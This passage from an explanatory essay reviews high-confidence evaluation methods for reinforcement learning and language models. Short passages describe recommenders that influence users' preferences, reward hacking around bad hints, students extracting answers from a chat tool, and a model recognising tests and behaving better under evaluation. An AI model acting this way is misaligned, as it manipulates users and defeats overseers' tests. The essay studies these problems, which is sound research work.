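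The evidence so far supports the critics. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes an early sepsis policy that seemed to outperform clinicians. A 2019 analysis by Jeter and colleagues found that this advantage was partly an artifact of the evaluation procedure. The policy also depended on how its designers divided patients' conditions into categories. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) finds that evaluation is largely inconsistent across healthcare studies and calls for a common standard.

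Rare treatments cause a separate problem, which would remain even without confounding. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator built from hospital records. It has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments, but only about an eighth of the combinations occurred often enough for its designers to estimate what happens next. The rest depend on an assumption. The default is that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in the same state, and an alternative setting assumes that it kills the patient. A policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival under the default, about the same as the clinicians, and 1% under the alternative.

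Alif and colleagues then asked which rankings would hold regardless of the rare treatments' true effects. Among comparisons involving at least one policy that uses these treatments, only 6.6% would hold. The figure rises to 46.3% assuming the lower-ranked policy's rare treatments are no better than the common ones, but nobody can check that assumption from the data. Without it, no policy provably beats the clinicians, or even random choice.

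Part of this result comes from the simulator. Clinicians sometimes use rare treatments too, so their patients' survival rate in the simulator could be anywhere from about 42% to 89%, whereas a real hospital can count how many of its patients survived. No such count exists for a new policy, and UnO, like SPIN, may lack the minimum action probabilities it needs for that policy's rare treatments. Policies that keep to common treatments do much better, and the best of them provably beats 16 of the 18 others in a fixed comparison. It is probably sensible to restrict the new policy to common treatments, although this rules out discovering that an unusual treatment works.

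### What better estimators can repair

Researchers have several methods for addressing these problems, which work better against noisy estimates than against confounding. A *doubly robust* estimator adds a model that predicts returns and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors. If an episode has a weight of 5.8, a return of 60 and a predicted return of 55, the weight multiplies the error of 5 instead of the return of 60. In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either the model or the action probabilities are correct. *DeepEN* (2025) uses this method to evaluate policies for feeding critically ill patients.

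In the invented hospital, though, both halves would fail together. A model fitted to the charts would wrongly predict that the drug lowers survival, and weights based on estimated probabilities would lead to the same error. Zhao therefore treats agreement among estimators as a useful check, but holds that the assumptions they share still need to be justified.

*Marginalized* estimators address the exponential growth. They weight each reward by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to bring a patient into the present state, instead of multiplying ratios over the whole history. If earlier actions had no effect on the present state, the divisor in the example would stay at 1.64 however long the episode. But the recorded state must contain everything relevant to the future, and a hospital chart is unlikely to do so. These estimators also add up average rewards step by step,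 which gives the mean return but not its distribution, so they do not directly reduce the data needed to bound CVaR.

A third reply is to combine estimators. *OPERA* (2024), by Allen Nie, Chandak and four co-authors, uses the bootstrap to estimate each method's error, then blends the methods to make the combined error small. The blend was more accurate than earlier approaches on tasks that included a sepsis simulator. The analyst no longer has to rely on a single estimator, but if the patient records are confounded, the resampled records will be too, so the bootstrap cannot reveal an error that every method shares.

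Soon after UnO, Audrey Huang and colleagues combined its approach with doubly robust estimation for problems with one decision per episode, and proved bounds for a broad class of risk measures. The documentation of SCOPE-RL, a software library for off-policy evaluation, lists their 2022 extension to sequences of decisions.

Some medical data problems have more specific remedies. Sepsis patients who recover quickly leave the hospital early, and their records stop. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) reweights the data to account for these departures, then computes confidence intervals and compares them with intervals that use only the complete cases. The paper presents its sepsis analysis only as a demonstration, because medical experts still need to review its model of who leaves.

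The healthcare records that suit UnO best come from software that randomizes its decisions. In a *micro-randomized trial*, a phone app repeatedly decides at random whether to send, for example, a suggestion to take a walk. The app can log the exact probability of each decision, which removes the confounding that makes hospital charts unreliable. But such trials often measure a short-term response, such as whether the person went for the walk, so even a tight bound on the worst tenth of outcomes may be weak evidence about long-term health.

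## Where critics part from the guarantees: feedback, practice and goals

SPIN assumes that drift comes from outside the system. When the system causes some of the drift itself, a policy's past performance may be a poor predictor of what will happen once that policy is deployed.

### When the system causes the drift

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot, an example that also appears in Chandak's thesis. The robot does one task a day, for a return of 10 if it runs or 8 if it walks. Running also wears down its motors, which slightly lowers the next day's return whether it runs or walks.

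Suppose each day of running lowers later returns by 1%. On any day, running still earns 25% more than walking, so a method that assumes the decline has outside causes will choose running every day. From day 24 the running robot earns less than 8 a day, and by day 48 a robot that had always walked would have earned more in total.

Like SPIN, the paper's method, OPEN, first uses importance sampling to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. Fitting a curve to those estimates would be misleading, because the behavior policy caused the decline they show. For example, if the robot mostly ran during data collection, its walking got worse too.

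OPEN therefore uses importance weights a second time, to estimate how performance would have changed from one day to the next if the new policy had been acting. Suppose the behavior policy ran on half the days and the new policy always walks. Walking earns 8 today. Tomorrow it will earn 7.92 if the robot runs today, and 8 if it walks. The plain average is 7.96, which suggests a steady decline. Giving a weight of 2 to days that follow walking and 0 to days that follow running produces 0.5 × 2 × 8 = 8, so a robot that keeps walking can expect no decline. In symbols,

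E[ Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) = j, running π ] = E[ ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ, running β ]

where ρᵢ is the weight of the whole of episode i, Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) is the estimate of the new policy's performance in the next episode, and Mᵢ is an environment in which its current performance is j.

OPEN then learns a rule that predicts each episode's performance from the one before, and applies it repeatedly to forecast future performance. Ordinary least squares would get the rule wrong even with unlimited data, because the estimates of earlier performance are noisy, and noise in a regression's input weakens the relation it finds. If the noise were as large as performance, a true coefficient of 0.99 would come out at about 0.5, and the forecast would halve with every episode. OPEN corrects for this with an *instrumental variable*, a quantity related to the input but not to the error in it. Older estimates qualify because they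 help predict the current episode's performance but are uncorrelated with the error in its estimate. OPEN uses them to smooth each episode's estimate before fitting the rule.

All this depends on an assumption that the paper calls higher-order stationarity. The way the world changes must stay the same over time, and a policy's past performance must be enough to predict how that performance will change next. The assumption may fail if two users click equally often but only one of them is becoming more extreme.

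Under this assumption, the paper proves that the fitted rule converges to the true one as episodes accumulate, provided the relations are linear and successive performance estimates are correlated. The proof covers a rule that looks back one episode, while the experiments used 300. Chandak left extending the proof to future work. In the robot simulation, the new policy ran more often than the old one, and OPEN correctly forecast that performance would fall faster after the switch. Its forecasts were also less biased than the earlier curve-fitting method's in simulations of a car with a wearing engine and of air ambulances that slow down with use. For the ambulances, though, its total error was relatively high when drift was fastest. Each prediction uses the weights of two episodes, which roughly squares the loss of precision described earlier for long sequences of decisions.

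OPEN produces a single forecast with no confidence interval, so it cannot serve as a safety test. Its designers write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They say this leaves a tough choice between intervals that assume a stable world and a forecast that allows for feedback but has no interval.

### Forecasting influence and approving of it

Users, unlike motors, have opinions about how they should change. Suppose a reader rates outraged political posts 4 out of 10 and long articles 6, but rates the outraged posts 9 after a month of seeing them. A method like OPEN could forecast that rise accurately, and a policy search using the forecast would score it as an improvement. The recommender would still have made things worse by the reader's original standards.

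*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this problem for AI systems in general. Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences are fixed. The paper argues that when preferences change, these methods can implicitly reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of what a system should do when preferences change, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. Adjusting how far ahead the system optimizes may partly help. A system that looks only one day ahead gains nothing from changing tomorrow's tastes, but a robot with the same limit always runs because it ignores any later effects.

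Chandak's thesis suggests that a system could use the feedback loop to steer how its environment changes. An engineer wants this for a motor, but many users would object to it in a recommender. A system can't tell these cases apart by forecasting better, which is a serious difficulty for extending his approach.

The danger may be smaller than it looks. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. It cites surveys in which users describe choosing content strategically, and psychological models in which people return to their earlier opinions after a temporary change. If most users behave this way, some of the influence will wear off. But users who learn to resist also change how the environment responds, which OPEN assumes stays fixed.

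### What a live trial can reveal

Chandak and his co-authors tested SPIN, UnO and OPEN in simulators. Simulators are a good place to start because, unlike hospitals, they let an experimenter run the hundreds or thousands of repetitions needed to measure a 5% error rate, and run an unsafe policy to confirm that it was unsafe. Their weakness is that they contain only the reactions their designers put into them.

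A live trial by Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), reported in *The GPT Surprise*, shows how much this can matter. The trial included 5,831 students in a free online programming course. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 60% of them a chat tool running GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and all students could take an optional exam nine days later. The tool was not a reinforcement learning system that updated itself from the students' results, but those running the course faced the kind of decision that SPIN addresses, whether to replace an existing practice with a new one.

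The practical safeguards included letting students ignore the tool and showing them a notice that it could make mistakes and might harm their learning. The tool's instructions discouraged it from giving homework solutions, but the researchers admit they spent too little time checking whether students could get around this. Students tried to extract answers in 1% to 4% of conversations. The researchers used confidence intervals to analyze the results, not to decide whether to offer the tool.

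Of the students offered the tool, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9). Homework completion fell by a similar amount. These results surprised the researchers, because new features announced in the same way had all increased engagement in earlier experiments in the same course, and a forecast from those records would have predicted another increase.

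Although participation fell overall, it was higher with the offer among students from the least developed countries, at 42.3% compared with 27.5% without it. That subgroup had only 180 students, and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the 15 hypotheses tested. The result is a reason to run another trial before deciding whether to treat these students differently.

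Live experiments matter for recommenders too, because a recommender learns from behavior that its own suggestions have shaped. If it wrongly predicts that a user dislikes jazz, it stops suggesting jazz, and its records never include the evidence that would correct the error. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how an outside intervention can break this loop by forcing the system to take in fresh data. The system can then correct its errors about users' tastes and match users better with content in the long run.

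A randomized trial also needs no importance weights and avoids confounding, but it exposes real people to the new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. It probably makes sense to screen out bad policies with an off-policy test first, then run a small trial to look for reactions that the records could not contain.

### The choice of what to measure

Would a high-confidence test have approved the chat tool? The answer depends on the outcome it measured:

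| Outcome | Offered the tool | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students who took the exam | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Average score of those who took it | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Average score, counting absent students as zero | 38.4 | 41.7 |

A test based on exam participation would have rejected the tool. A test based on the scores of students who took the exam would have been borderline, since the 90% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 1.89 points. Counting absent students as zero makes the tool look harmful again, but Nie and colleagues object that a student who skips an optional exam may know the material well.

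Even the fall in participation is hard to interpret, and the researchers consider two explanations. Some students may have lost heart because they feared that AI would take programming jobs, which would be a harm. Others may have found that they learned faster by talking to ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site and no longer needed the course, which might be a benefit.

Of the students offered the tool, 14.2% used it before the exam. The study's more hopeful finding is that using it raised these adopters' scores by an estimated 6.86 points. Adopters were already more active in the course than other students, so Nie and colleagues used the random offer as an instrumental variable rather than compare the two groups directly. If the offer affects scores only by leading some students to use the tool, dividing the offer's average effect by the share who adopted gives the effect on adopters.

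This estimate is weak evidence. Its 90% interval runs from 0.30 to 14.13 points, and it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also relies on a model to fill in scores for the majority of students who skipped the exam. Without those scores, the estimate is 4.49 points and its interval includes zero. Dividing 0.67 by 0.142 gives about 4.7 points, so the larger published figure depends on the details of the estimation.

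Nobody can verify the assumption that the offer affected scores only through use of the tool, and the fall in participation gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose the tool taught nobody anything, but the offer led some students who would have averaged 77 to skip the exam. Their absence would raise the average from 86.1 to 87.0, the whole observed difference. A score of 77 is only about half a standard deviation below the average, so this is quite possible. The evidence that the offer reduced participation is much stronger than the evidence that the tool improved learning.

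Clicks raise a similar problem for recommenders. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that people's online behavior is a poor guide to their second-order desires, the desires they want to have. Someone who watches videos until 3 a.m. may wish they wanted to sleep. The paper draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that revealing people's preferences takes introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices. If Sen is right, a tight lower bound on watch time could certify a policy that users would reject on reflection.

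Chandak has worked on part of this problem. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) consider the common case where the true goal gives a program little guidance along the way. A designer may reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, then add extra rewards as hints to help it learn faster. Bad hints can outweigh the goal. In one experiment, the program earned 100 for reaching the goal and 50 each time it entered the central square. Three entries are worth more than finishing, so a program that simply adds the rewards may circle there forever.

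Their method, BARFI, learns how much weight to give the hints. An inner loop trains a policy on a blend of the goal reward, the hints and a learned correction. An outer loop evaluates the resulting policy by the goal reward alone and adjusts the blend. It also favors blends that give useful feedback quickly. In the maze, BARFI learned to penalize entering the center. On a pole-balancing task with deliberately bad hints, it scored about 476 out of 500, while simply adding the hints to the goal reward scored 9.

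BARFI assumes the goal reward is correct. Gupta and colleagues define a misspecified hint as one that can change which policy is best under that reward. If a school's goal reward counts completed lessons and a teacher adds a hint that favors understanding, BARFI may learn to ignore the hint. The method protects against careless hints, but the designer must still choose the right goal. The experiments were also limited to simulated control tasks.

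### High-confidence tests for language models

Thomas's group has since applied the Seldonian template to language models. Developers commonly tune these models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use one set of comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and another to train a cost model that scores harm.

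The method, HC-RLHF, applies the template's search and test to prompts. The search trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of average harm below a limit. In the test, the model answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test checks whether average harm is within the limit. Because the model can answer these prompts without any user seeing the results, the test needs neither importance weights nor records of action probabilities.

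Chittepu and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 10% and ran 30 trials with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. No trial returned a model that exceeded the harm limit. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% target. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training worked but not whether the test can catch a bad model.

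They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average harm without a statistical guarantee. They trained a larger model at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts for harmlessness. It rated HC-RLHF's answer better in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, and called the rest ties. The result is promising, but it comes from small models and one run per limit.

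The guarantee covers harm as measured by the cost model. If the people who compared the answers overlooked subtle medical errors, the cost model will probably miss them too. The experimenters used the same cost model to train the language model, test it and count failures, so the failure rate would not include any harm that the cost model misses.

The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose a model's answers have an average harm score of −2 on ordinary prompts and 50 on one dangerous kind, with a limit of zero. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, the average is −1.48 and the model can pass. If 10% are, the average is 3.2, which is above the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Dangerous prompts that work will spread, so releasing the model may itself change the mix.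 OPEN is designed to forecast this same feedback, but here some users are trying to cause the failure.

The t-test also assumes that answers to held-out prompts are a fair sample of the answers users will receive. Unlike a simple dosing formula, a language model could break this assumption by recognizing a test from the wording of a prompt and answering more carefully than it would elsewhere. More test prompts of the same kind would not help. Testers would have to make the test indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence of how the model works that does not depend on its answers.

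People who value narrow guarantees can accept all of this, and their best argument is that the alternative is often worse. As Chittepu and colleagues point out, a developer who uses Safe RLHF cannot reliably know in advance whether the model will stay within a given limit. To use a test with a stated error rate, the developer has to define harm in a form that others can criticize, and the test blocks release when the evidence is insufficient.

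Critics who see the main danger elsewhere can reply that the worst harms may be ones nobody knows how to define. The 2024 comparison of eight definitions supports them on one important harm, the manipulation of preferences, because none of the definitions was satisfactory. A developer could also treat a passed test as proof of general safety, which would make the test itself a source of risk.

The critics have the stronger case about advanced AI, where neither the measure of harm nor the test itself may be trustworthy. The tests are still useful, because a model that fails a well-chosen test for a known harm should not be released, whatever other dangers it poses. Organizations concerned with extreme risks from AI have helped pay for this narrow work. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave a gift to support the research on BARFI, and the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future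 Fund support one of the laboratories behind HC-RLHF.
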